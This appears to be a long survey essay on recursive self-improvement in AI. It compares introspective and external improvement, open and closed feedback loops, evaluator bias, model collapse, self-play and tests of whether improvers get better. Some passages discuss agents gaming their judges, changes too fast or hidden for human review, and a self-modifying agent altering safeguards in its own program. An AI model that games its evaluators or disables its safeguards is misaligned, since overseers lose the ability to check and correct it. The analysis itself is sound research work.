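To guard against luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate near the bottom of the plausible range. If that estimate is the 5th percentile, a judge that gets 9 out of 10 verdicts right scores about 0.64, while one that gets 85 out of 100 right scores about 0.78. This does not protect against a judge that does well on the examples but badly on new kinds of work.

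On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, RQGM's best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks. A similar search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%, and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8% in a simple standard harness. At equal cost, the two searches had found agents with similar scores during the search, but the fixed-evaluator search then stalled while RQGM kept improving. Both searches used software tests, so the result suggests that an evolving AI reviewer can add to tests but doesn't show that it can replace them.

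The results for papers and proofs are harder to interpret because AI judges also gave the final scores. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by RQGM's best writer, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. The search that produced the best writer used about five times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search, but another RQGM writer reached 38.8% with nearly equal token use. The panel included RQGM's own reviewer, and no humans reviewed the papers.

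RQGM's best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed system with 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues removed RQGM's own grader from the panel, RQGM's agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08. Both differences are far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show which system writes better proofs.

### Self-play with a fixed algorithm as the improver

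In self-play, a fixed training algorithm makes the changes. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using a neural network to search ahead before each move. The algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better training data. Zhang and colleagues credit self-play with superhuman performance in chess and Go. Writers disagree about whether this counts as RSI, but the rules of the game do determine the winner independently of the network.

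Recent "zero-data" methods use self-play to train language models without problems or answers written by people, though the models have already learned from human text. In R-Zero, a Challenger writes problems for a Solver, and both start as copies of the same model. According to Chen and colleagues, the Challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, and methods of this kind work very well when a program can check the answers.

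R-Zero has no such program. It relies on the Solver's most common answer, which may explain why its accuracy eventually declined in the test by Wang, Li and colleagues. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the Solver responds nine times independently. If each response has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and training tends to reinforce the correct answer. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is wrong just as often, and training tends to reinforce the mistake. As the Challenger's problems get harder, the Solver's most common answer may be wrong on more of them.

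### How loops fail without an outside check

Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure a self-confirming loop. When the same weights produce and judge an answer, the judgment is likely to repeat the answer's mistakes. They cite work by Tan and colleagues on training that rewards a model for confidence. Such training rewards confident mistakes too much, which makes the model more likely to repeat them. This can happen even when the model has not learned to exploit its judge.

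AI reviewers can have a related bias towards AI-written work. Iacob and colleagues found that the reviewer from their fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions. The correction assumes that the AI-written papers didn't deserve their higher acceptance rate, but nobody had people read the papers to check this.

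Model collapse is a different problem, in which models that train on earlier models' outputs lose the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 outputs on average, and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that none of those outputs contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, later models can't recover the fact from their predecessors' outputs. This example is only a rough guide because real models also generalise. However, Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on generated data caused this kind of loss.

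Researchers disagree about how serious a threat collapse is. Some regard it as an engineering problem that can be controlled by carefully selecting data. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

A loop can also lose diversity in the problems it generates. If a problem-writing model earns rewards for a narrow range of problems, it may produce little else, and the solving model then has less to learn from. This can happen even when the judgements are accurate. DGM avoids a similar loss by letting new agents descend from any agent in its archive, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse when each agent had to build on the latest version. As a comparable safeguard, AIDE²'s final agent divided its work among five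 strategies and, every five steps, tried a different one on its best solution.

An outside check isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which a model learned to write code from a genuine pass-or-fail signal. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard limits on how far the weights move didn't prevent the collapse, which seems to have come from the training process rather than a faulty signal.

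### Whether gains track the strength of the verifier

Chen and colleagues rank judges in a "verification hierarchy" that runs from proof checkers through software tests and learned judges down to a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. They observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement tend to use the judges at the top. Their examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for matrix multiplication that Google used in its AI infrastructure. Systems that write whole research papers have had less convincing results, because no program can check whether a paper is good.

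Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Comparisons between fields can't establish it, since mathematics and programming differ from paper-writing in many ways besides how easy the results are to check. Experiments that change only the feedback are more informative. Huang and colleagues tested the same models on the same questions with and without access to the correct answers, and accuracy rose with the answers and fell without them. The Mirror Loop result also supports the pattern, because adding one outside check to the same process changed the outcome.

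The SAT results complicate the hierarchy because some models made large gains while relying entirely on their own judgement, which ranks lowest. A model can apply a reliable checking procedure itself if the procedure is simple enough, so how easy a task is to check may matter as much as who checks it. A weaker judge can also be useful alongside a stronger one. RQGM's coding agent improved when an AI reviewer supplemented the software tests.

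Stronger judges also cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't assess an essay, so a developer who wants to improve a model's writing may have to use a learned judge and watch for signs that the model is exploiting it.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table gives one main result for each of the four combinations, with two for external improvement in an open loop.

| Experiment | What judged the result | Score before and after | When gains stopped |
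|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-correction on SAT** (introspective, closed) | The model during revision; the benchmark afterwards | 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large | Unknown, since there was only one revision |
| **SEAL** (arguably introspective, open) | Reference answers | 32.7% to 47.0% | Little gain after two rounds |
| **DGM** (external, open) | Software tests | 20.0% to 50.0% | The run had a fixed length of 80 rounds |
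| **AIDE²** (external, open) | Scores on hidden data | 0.703 to 0.778 | No gain after step 85 of 99 |
| **RQGM on DeepSWE** (external, partly closed) | Software tests and an evolving AI reviewer | 68.8% in a simple harness to 82.1% | Later than in a search with a fixed evaluator |

DGM has one of the largest rises, but that doesn't show its method is better than RQGM's, because the systems used different models and benchmarks. Even scores on the same benchmark can be misleading. On Polyglot, RQGM reached 71.7% and DGM reached 30.7%, but RQGM used GPT-5.5 and DGM used the much older o3-mini. For a more useful comparison, Iacob and colleagues ran a fixed-evaluator search with the same model as RQGM, and it reached 69.9%.

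AI judges differ from one another even more than benchmarks do. When the four AI reviewers in the RQGM experiment assessed papers from the same writer, one accepted 1% of them and another accepted 64%. So an acceptance rate means little without knowing the reviewer, and a higher rate in one study than in another could be due entirely to a more lenient reviewer.

Budgets also vary. AIDE² gave every agent the same amount of money per task, while self-correction used several times as many model calls as its baseline. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 34 ways to spend extra computation on answering questions. The best method gained 7.1 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computation.

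Finally, a system that starts with a weak harness has more room to improve. Zhang and colleagues gave DGM's first agent only two basic tools so that improvements would be easy to see. AIDE² also began with a simplified agent. Its grade rose by 0.075, but the first 0.046 only brought it level with the agent that Weco's engineers had already built.

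## Whether loop structure and mode of improvement are independent

Researchers have built systems that fit, or nearly fit, all four combinations of introspective or external improvement with an open or closed loop. A system's mode of improvement therefore doesn't seem to settle what kind of loop it runs in. The two could still be connected in other ways, because "independent" can mean three things:

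- **Logical independence:** every combination is possible.
- **Statistical independence:** knowing whether a system improves introspectively or externally gives no information about whether its loop is open or closed.
- **Causal independence:** changing one feature leaves the other alone.

For example, a household can have solar panels, an electric car, both or neither, so the two are logically independent. They are probably not statistically independent, since people who can afford one can more easily afford the other. But removing the panels wouldn't cause the household to lose the car.

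According to strawberry-calm, whether a loop is open or closed is orthogonal to recursion, but that claim doesn't settle how loop structure relates to introspective and external improvement.

### Combining each mode with outside information

When "closed" means closed to outside information, the case for logical independence has three premises:

1. Whether improvement is introspective or external depends on how the improver is related to the target and what access it has.
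2. Whether the loop is closed depends on where its data and judgements come from.
3. The improver's relation to the target doesn't determine where the data and judgements come from.

If all three are true, either mode can occur in either kind of loop. The first two follow from the definitions, although the second covers more than the evaluator. An AI that reads a newly published paper before proposing a change has brought in outside information, even if it then grades the change itself.

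The third premise can fail if one draws the system's boundary carelessly. If a single boundary around the model being improved is used for both distinctions, an external improver is outside it, so anything the improver contributes is outside information. External improvement in a closed loop is then a contradiction. The combination makes sense only with two boundaries, a small one around the model and a larger one around the loop. For example, if a research agent and the model it works on run together on a sealed computer, the agent is outside the model but inside the loop.

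*Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* includes studying earlier literature and running experiments in its description of external improvement. Neither activity requires an open loop. The agent on the sealed computer could read a library that its developers had loaded in advance, and its experiments could consist of running the target model. Its improvement would still be external, because it would be working on another system by ordinary research methods. External improvement would always be open if the literature had to be new and the experiments had to measure the outside world.

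If a "purely introspective" loop is one in which the target does everything, including the judging, then by definition it can't have an outside evaluator. A more serious argument against outside evaluation relies on privileged access. If only the target can observe what it has changed, an outsider can't examine the change, and so apparently can't evaluate it.

But an evaluator can judge a change by its effects. A chess coach can tell from a player's results that the player has improved, without knowing how the player's thinking has changed. Likewise, an evaluator can tell from benchmark results that an AI has improved, without knowing what changed inside it.

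Agents that changed themselves under outside evaluation existed before language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work from the 1990s by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, on agents that altered parts of their own learning strategy while they ran. The success-story algorithm backtracked through these changes and undid those that had not led to a long-term acceleration of reward. The agents made the changes themselves, but rewards from their environment determined which changes lasted.

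Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, relies more on internal evaluation. It can rewrite its own code, including its theorem prover, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. It still receives outside information through rewards from its environment. Comparing the two designs shows that when an agent makes a change itself, the decision to keep that change can depend on either an internal proof or later results.

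These agents are introspective only by the weaker standard, since an outsider could read the same code. If a program can't have any access to itself that outsiders lack, then introspective improvement in the strict sense is impossible in both open and closed loops. That would rule out two of the four combinations, but whether introspection is possible still wouldn't depend on the kind of loop.

### Combining each mode with human review

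The argument is different when "closed" means closed to human review:

1. Human review is a condition on retention, so a change lasts only if a person approves it.
2. A person can apply this condition to any change that can wait for an answer.
3. Introspective and external changes can both wait.

The third premise is the doubtful one. In the narrow sense of RSI that Lermen describes, an AI instance rewrites the algorithm it is running on, so it may use a change immediately. But the instance could write the change to a file and pause for review, or a copy could try the change while the original waits. The pause may be expensive and the reviewer may not understand the change, but these are practical obstacles. A reviewer who approves an incomprehensible change because test scores went up is still reviewing it, though poorly.

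EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, modified itself but also relied on human judgement. Ren and colleagues explain that it represented its own problem-solving rules as code, which it could generate, modify and test. In 1987 Schmidhuber pointed out that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its outputs and removed unproductive rules.

External improvement can also happen without review. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model. For four rounds over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched training runs and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human submission. People had specified the objective and the range of options.

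The system still depended on outside information. Partway through, candidates began to reach record scores on its development metric without doing better on the external one, so the system started treating a high development score as evidence against a candidate.

If human reviewers count as outside the loop, a loop completely closed to outside information cannot include human review. That leaves three possible patterns of closure, and both modes can occur with each. MOSS, the last example in the table, comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues' catalogue of methods. It turns failures during deployment into changes to an agent's source code, tests the rebuilt agent and requires consent before releasing a fix.

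| | Introspective (weaker standard) | External |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside information or human review** | A model revises its answer using only its own judgement | An AI writes harnesses for a copy of itself, invents the tasks and judges the results |
| **Outside information without human review** | Agents using the success-story algorithm | A-Evolve-Training |
| **Outside information and human review** | EURISKO | MOSS |

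The logical claim therefore holds for both kinds of closure. For closure to outside information, it holds only if the loop's boundary can be wider than the target's.

### How three surveys sort the systems

Testing the statistical claim requires a collection of systems sorted by both features. Three surveys from 2026 come close, but none uses exactly these two distinctions.

Chen and colleagues combine the three levels of human involvement with four categories of what a system improves:

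- its behaviour during deployment, including its harness (393 papers)
- its policy, meaning the way it chooses what to do, through a training phase (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- the research process itself (139)

Another 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The four categories and three levels form a grid of twelve cells. Most of the literature is in the middle row, human-on-the-loop. The closed-loop row has few papers in any category, and the fewest in automated research.

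This uneven grid is weak evidence of dependence. If the same small fraction of papers in every category studied closed loops, the closed row would be sparse everywhere, even though a paper's category wouldn't help predict its loop. The research column would also have the fewest closed-loop papers, because it has the fewest papers overall. At a rate of 5% in every category (an invented figure), there would be about 20 closed-loop papers on deployment and 7 on automated research. Chen and colleagues give totals for the categories but describe the cells in words, so a reader can't check whether the research column has fewer closed-loop papers than a uniform rate would produce.

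The categories also don't match the modes well. Automated research is external improvement, but the deployment category includes both models that reread their own answers and agents whose harnesses are edited by a separate system.

Ren and colleagues first sort methods by whether they update the model's weights or the harness. They then divide weight updates by the source of the learning signal, which is "intrinsic" if it comes from training examples the agent generates or judgements it makes, and "extrinsic" if it comes from interacting with a real or simulated environment. Many systems mix these signals, so they classify each method by its main one.

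"Intrinsic" here describes the signal, so it is closer to "closed" than to "introspective". It isn't equivalent to either, because one method in the group for self-generated examples keeps only solutions that pass external checks such as unit tests. Ren and colleagues divide harness updates by component (prompts, memory, tools and the full harness) rather than by signal source, so the main headings don't allow a comparison of signal sources across all methods.

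The same survey also distinguishes two ways an agent can refer to itself. An agent can cause its own improvement indirectly, by producing data for a training algorithm, or it can directly edit its own prompts, memory, tools or control code. This distinction is closer to one between modes of improvement. However, Ren and colleagues' framework pairs the indirect way with weight updates and the direct way with harness updates, so a strong association between how an agent refers to itself and what gets updated would only reflect the survey's definitions.

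Zhou, Yu and colleagues use nine dimensions, in four groups:

- **Target:** which part of the agent changes.
- **Organisation:** who makes the update, and whether versions form a chain, a tree or a graph.
- **Schedule and scope:** whether improvement happens before or during use, how often updates occur, and how widely the agent can reuse them.
- **Feedback and selection:** where feedback comes from, what form it takes, and what a change must achieve to be kept.

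The updater is "Self" if the agent that improves also produces the change, "Teacher" if a separate component produces it from the agent's records, and "Joint" if both contribute. Feedback can come from a training or development set, a benchmark, the environment, a program that checks results, a language model or a person, or from several of these. The catalogue lists both features for every method, so a reader can compare them directly.

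### Who makes the update and where feedback comes from

The catalogue contains 107 methods. The table sorts them by updater and by whether a language model supplies all, some or none of the feedback. The counts are a new tally of the catalogue's entries, and the calculations that follow are not from the survey either. The number in brackets is the count to expect if the two features were independent:

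expected count = (row total × column total) / overall total.

For example, 15 methods have Self as the updater and 6 use only model feedback, so the expected number with both is 15 × 6 / 107, or about 0.8.

| Updater | Model feedback only | Model feedback and other sources | Other sources only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self** | 0 (0.8) | 11 (11.2) | 4 (2.9) | 15 |
| **Teacher** | 2 (4.0) | 56 (53.8) | 14 (14.1) | 72 |
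| **Joint** | 4 (1.0) | 12 (13.5) | 2 (3.5) | 18 |
| **Self and Teacher** | 0 (0.1) | 1 (1.5) | 1 (0.4) | 2 |
| **Total** | 6 | 80 | 21 | 107 |

Self and Teacher methods look similar. All 15 Self methods and 70 of the 72 Teacher methods use at least one source besides a language model. The empty cell for Self is weak evidence of a difference, because a random draw of six methods from the 107 would contain no Self methods about 39% of the time. Programs check results in 10 of the 15 Self methods (67%) and 45 of the 72 Teacher methods (63%).

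The Joint row is the exception, with four methods that use only model feedback when about one would be expected. In a random draw of six methods, four or more would be Joint only about 0.7% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after counting and the four methods aren't independent inventions. In all four, one component writes questions or prompts for another, and two of them, R-Zero and VisPlay, share three authors.

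The apparent shortage of Self methods with only model feedback also depends on how one or two methods are labelled. Whether R-Zero and VisPlay belong in the Self row depends on the meaning of "self". In each, both components start from the same base model, so one could argue that the updater is Self. Moving these two methods would give the Self row 2 methods with only model feedback, compared with an expected 0.95. DMoA learns which agents to consult from the uncertainty in their outputs, but the catalogue also lists a training or development set among its feedback sources. If that set supplies only questions, then all the judgement comes from the models. Reclassifying DMoA alone would give the Self row 1 such method, compared with an expected 0.98.

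### What the counts can't show

The updater label "Self" is only a proxy for introspection. It includes an agent that rewrites its own code from logs, and the catalogue doesn't record whether a system has privileged access to its own internal states. The labels can also separate similar systems. HGM and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, but Zhou, Yu and colleagues label HGM as Self and the Darwin Gödel Machine as Joint.

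The source of feedback is also an imperfect proxy for whether a loop is closed. VisPlay uses only model feedback but learns from images it didn't create, so its loop isn't closed to outside information. The language model that gives feedback could also be developed separately, in which case its feedback would be independent of the agent.

The catalogue is even less useful for studying human review. It lists a person as a source of feedback for only five methods. None of them is a Self method, but only 0.7 would be expected if loop structure and mode of improvement were independent. Most of the five don't involve a person approving changes. R-Few, for example, uses a few human-labelled examples, and DemoEvolve uses human demonstrations. Only the descriptions of MOSS and EvoTrainer mention consent or human confirmation before a new version is adopted.

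Papers are also not a random sample of systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer subjects where results are easy to check, because experiments there are fast and publishable. This would make open loops look more common than they are, for both modes. They also warn that outsiders see only what leading laboratories choose to publish. A single annotator classified their corpus, starting from rules based on titles and abstracts, and about 54 of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were only marginally relevant.

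Finally, the sample of Self methods is small. Even if one in ten such methods used only model feedback, a sample of 15 would have about a 21% chance of including none that did. The catalogue therefore gives no good evidence that the updater and the source of feedback are related, but it can't establish that they are independent. There are no known cases of introspection in the strict sense, so the statistical claim remains untested there.

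### Changes too fast or too hidden to review

An experimenter can often change either a system's loop structure or its mode of improvement without changing the other. Srikanth and colleagues replaced the improver in AIDE² and kept the same grading. The Mirror Loop experiment added an outside check without replacing the model that revised its own work. But developers choose the parts of a system together, and one choice can make another slow, risky or useless.

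A system that changes itself during a computation would be difficult for humans to review. If, for illustration, it made one change per second and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, waiting for approval every time would reduce its rate from 3,600 changes an hour to six. A developer who wanted the speed would have a strong reason to review only a sample of the changes, or none.

A separate problem is that some changes are harder to see than others. Ren and colleagues note that changes to a harness remain explicit and inspectable, whereas what a model learns through training is hidden in its weights. A temporary change in a model's activations might leave no record unless someone had arranged to log it.

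Introspective improvement reduces human review only to the extent that it involves faster or less readable changes, and improvement without introspection can have the same effect. If a private observation led a model to add one line to its prompt, an engineer could review that line in seconds. But an external research agent could start a training run that changed billions of weights, and nobody could review them one by one.

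Self-modification could also remove the review mechanism. Chen and colleagues describe an argument that an agent with enough control over its own running program could alter any safeguard inside that program, so the safeguard would have to run outside the memory the agent can reach. An external improver working on a separate copy wouldn't automatically be able to alter the approval process, but it could gain that ability if developers gave it access to the deployment system.

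Influence can also run the other way, because requiring review can limit which changes a system may make. SHARP, a system for financial trading agents, revises a structured set of rules instead of letting prompts evolve freely. Chen and colleagues explain that people can audit the rules, compare versions and undo changes. SHARP's designers chose what the agent could change partly so that people could check the changes.

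### Models that misjudge their own changes

If a model can't tell whether its revision is better, a designer who wants reliable gains needs evidence from outside the model, such as a test result or feedback from an environment. Chen and colleagues report a shift towards such evidence in research on models that revise their own answers. After the early negative results, almost every new system in their corpus used an external signal, and papers about self-correction without one became rare.

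Research on reusable skills provides another example. A skill is usually a written procedure paired with code, and an agent loads it when needed. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several later methods try to close this gap with better feedback. Zhou, Yu and colleagues describe one, SkillRevise, which uses records of a skill's use and a verifier's feedback to find defects in the skill, then returns the best version it has tested.

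However, external improvement faces this pressure too. In a test called SoundnessBench, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Chen and colleagues report that the models were pervasively optimistic, rating proposals as sounder than human reviewers had. An external improver that relied on an AI to choose its research plans would therefore also need other evidence. If poor judgement pushes both modes towards outside information, closed loops will be rare in both, and knowing the mode will reveal little about the loop. The Self and Teacher rows in the table are similar, which fits this explanation, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

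The pressure may still be stronger for introspective improvement, because a model that judges its own changes tends to repeat its own mistakes. A separate improver might have different blind spots, especially if it came from another model family. The catalogue can't be used to measure this difference, because it has too few Self methods and doesn't record whether the judge shares weights with the agent.

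Better introspection would weaken the pressure. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models have an internal "value axis", a direction in their activations that tracks whether the current attempt is going well. If a model could use that signal reliably, its designers would need outside tests less. Ren and colleagues describe an early method that relies on introspection, Test-Time Self-Improvement, in which an agent uses estimates of its own uncertainty to find cases it handles badly. It then writes training examples for those cases and fine-tunes on them. The method depends on good uncertainty estimates, since an agent that is confidently wrong will probably skip the cases where it most needs training.

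Loop structure and mode of improvement are therefore probably not causally independent in practice, even though experimenters can often separate the components. The evidence is stronger for the effect of poor self-assessment, because researchers repeatedly responded to it by adding outside signals. The effect on human review is mostly hypothetical, since no known system rewrites its own cognition quickly enough to test it. Introspective improvement may lead developers to use less human review, which could make the loop more closed, but also more outside information, which could make it more open.

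## How both distinctions relate to recursive self-improvement

One round is usually enough to identify a system's loop structure and mode of improvement. Identifying recursion takes at least two rounds, because it depends on what one round contributes to the next. Writers also disagree about how much a round must contribute for the process to count as recursive.

### Four kinds of definition

Cunningham's collection of June 2026 quotes definitions from Good's 1965 paper onwards. The definitions of RSI there and in later papers are mostly of four kinds:

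- **Improving the ability to improve.** According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky defined RSI as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks.
- **Modifying oneself, keeping the change and building on it.** Zhou, Yu and colleagues use the term when a system modifies itself, keeps the change, and uses the new version both for later tasks and for further changes.
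- **Designing a successor autonomously.** Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people.
- **Sustaining an acceleration.** Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that AI can speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They prefer this term because people use "RSI" so inconsistently.

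Clark has used more than one of these. In a 2026 newsletter that Cunningham quotes, he distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get a compounding speedup in productivity.

A system can meet one definition but not another. A-MEM, one of the methods in Zhou, Yu and colleagues' survey, turns records of an agent's interactions into organised notes and revises the links between them. The agent keeps the notes and builds on them, so A-MEM meets the survey's definition. But notes about customers' preferences would help an agent serve those customers without making it better at taking notes, so A-MEM could fail the ability-to-improve definition.

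The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) comes closer to both, because its agents use their improved code to make further edits. It doesn't design a successor autonomously, since a company supplies its language model and the researchers set fixed rules for the search. Its 80 rounds also did not show progress speeding up.

Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow if a machine could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A fully automated laboratory could therefore produce successors ever more slowly, while a laboratory staffed by humans could get enough help from AI to keep accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly says that a whole research arrangement, including people, agents and automated evaluators,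 may be recursive. It adds that a larger role for AI doesn't by itself show that the process is recursive.

None of the four definitions mentions outside information or privileged access. Only the successor definition limits what people may do, and someone could still approve the finished successor. Cunningham's collection includes one definition closer to introspection. In 2007 Stephen Omohundro described a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself, but an engineer could have the same understanding.

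### Whether the next improver depends on this gain

The ability-to-improve definition leads to a structural test of whether the next round's improver depends on the gain made in this one. If the next round's proposals would be the same with the gain removed from the improver but kept in the target, the loop isn't recursive.

A coding agent that writes itself a better editing tool passes, because it uses the tool to make its next edit. The main run of AIDE² fails, even though each rewrite started from better code than the last, because the agent proposing the rewrites never changed. Similarly, an author can improve a manuscript over ten revisions without getting better at revising.

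The test covers only part of what people expect from recursion. An improver can depend on earlier gains without getting better, or get better too slowly to sustain progress, so separate evidence is needed to show whether it gets better and whether it does so fast enough.

### An improver that can edit itself

Agents can't edit one part of DGM's improver, a handwritten procedure that examines an agent's code and past results and writes an instruction for what to change next. Agents do get better at carrying out these instructions as they improve on their test tasks, but only because those tasks also involve programming. If DGM trained agents to write poetry, getting better at poetry wouldn't help them edit their code.

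*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the whole procedure for proposing changes editable. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

This brought no advantage on programming tasks. The hyperagents' score on the Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to DGM's. They did better than the original DGM at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. The original DGM had a median score of 0 on this task, and a version whose instruction procedure the researchers had rewritten by hand for it scored 0.590. The hyperagents scored 0.710 without that help, although their lead over the hand-customised version wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers used the first meta agent throughout, the median score was again 0.

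Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improvers directly. They moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations to produce better task agents and could not change itself during the test. The score was the gain of the best task agent over the starting one.

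| What the researchers transferred | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| **Task agent only** | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| **Meta agent only** | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| **Both** | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The transferred hyperagents had acquired ways to track performance across versions and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for any task. This is good evidence that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved.

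The gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting task agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 comes from learning the format. The head start also shrank as the hyperagents kept editing themselves. After 200 iterations, those that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

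In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluation, or the rule that chose which agent to modify next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

Every such system can also be described as fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that, if the outside resources stay the same, one unchanging program could simulate the entire process, including every edit to the improver. Whether an update procedure counts as fixed therefore depends on the level of description, much as a computer's processor stays the same while its software changes. For recursion, the relevant level is the one that determines how good the next proposal will be.

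The same paper describes Dream-RSI, a system in which only that level changes. It replays past searches in simulation to find better ways of exploring, then uses them in new searches, while the underlying coding agent stays the same.

### Whether self-play is recursive

The structural test helps with the dispute over self-play that led to strawberry-calm's grid. One commenter on *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* counted self-play as RSI because it is a feedback loop that needs no external source of training. The commenter didn't think it should be disqualified just because gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, makes the changes. The commenter also argued that if a method reached superhuman ability without outside training data, people would expect the name RSI to apply to it and to little else.

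On the other hand, strawberry-calm requires an AI to decide what to do with the games, and gradient descent doesn't decide anything. *Hyperagents* adds that the learning algorithms used in self-play remain fixed and human-designed.

Both sides agree on how self-play works but disagree about what counts as part of the improver. Self-play fails the structural test if the improver is gradient descent alone, because that algorithm is the same after a million games. It passes if the improver includes whatever produces the training targets, because in a program like AlphaGo Zero those targets get better as the network improves.

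The wider boundary is more informative because it separates self-play from ordinary training. A network that learns to recognise photographs from human labels also changes at every step, but its labels don't improve. In self-play, the training targets improve because the network does. This recursion is limited, since the system improves the targets it learns from but can never discover a better way to learn from them.

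The requirement in strawberry-calm that an AI decide what to change concerns who does the improving, so a loop can be recursive without meeting it.

### Why a good score need not mean a good improver

Passing the structural test doesn't show that the later improver is better, and a benchmark score can be a poor guide to whether it is. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a search over coding agents, therefore judges agents by their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), HGM combines the results of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) into a measure called clade-level metaproductivity.

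The two measures can disagree. Suppose that agent A fixes 30 of 50 bugs, and each of its four descendants fixes 25. Agent B fixes only 24, but each of its four descendants fixes 34. A is the better choice by individual score, but B is better by clade, because B and its descendants make 160 repairs in 250 attempts, compared with 130 for A and its descendants.

A clade with few members gives an unreliable estimate, so HGM uses Thompson sampling. For each clade, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that fit the results so far, then develops the clade with the highest draw. HGM therefore develops successful clades most often but still sometimes picks little-tested ones. The HGM paper also includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure for every agent would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, though in practice HGM has only estimates.

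Clade performance also mixes an agent's skill at improving with the quality of its starting point. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so they may do well because the ancestor was already good at programming. To separate the two, researchers need an experiment in which two improvers start with the same target.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "swap test" for a comparison in which an earlier and a later improver each work on an identical copy of one system, with the same budget. A record of the original run can't replace this test, because the improver and the system it was improving changed together. For example, suppose any improver can add 0.1 to system A's score and 0.8 to system B's. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would seem eight times as good, even though the two are equally able.

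This limits what DGM's best-known control experiment shows. The experiment compared the full system with a run in which the original agent made every change. Once the two runs had produced different agents, their improvers no longer had the same agents to modify. The experiment shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but not how a late improver would compare with an early one on the same agent.

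The result of a swap test can also be misread. A late network from self-play would probably train a fresh network faster than an early one could. But some of that advantage would come from passing on what the late network had already learned, which is little evidence of whether it could train another network to surpass it.

### How often researchers test the improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 114 that built and tested an improving system. Of these, 90 describe their own system as RSI. They then recorded what each of the 90 had tested:

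- 81 (90%) evaluated the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, at least in part.
- 54 (60%) used evaluation tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions.
- 20 (22%) ran the whole loop more than once and evaluated the results independently of the development scores.
- 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 4 of these ran a swap test with matched budgets.

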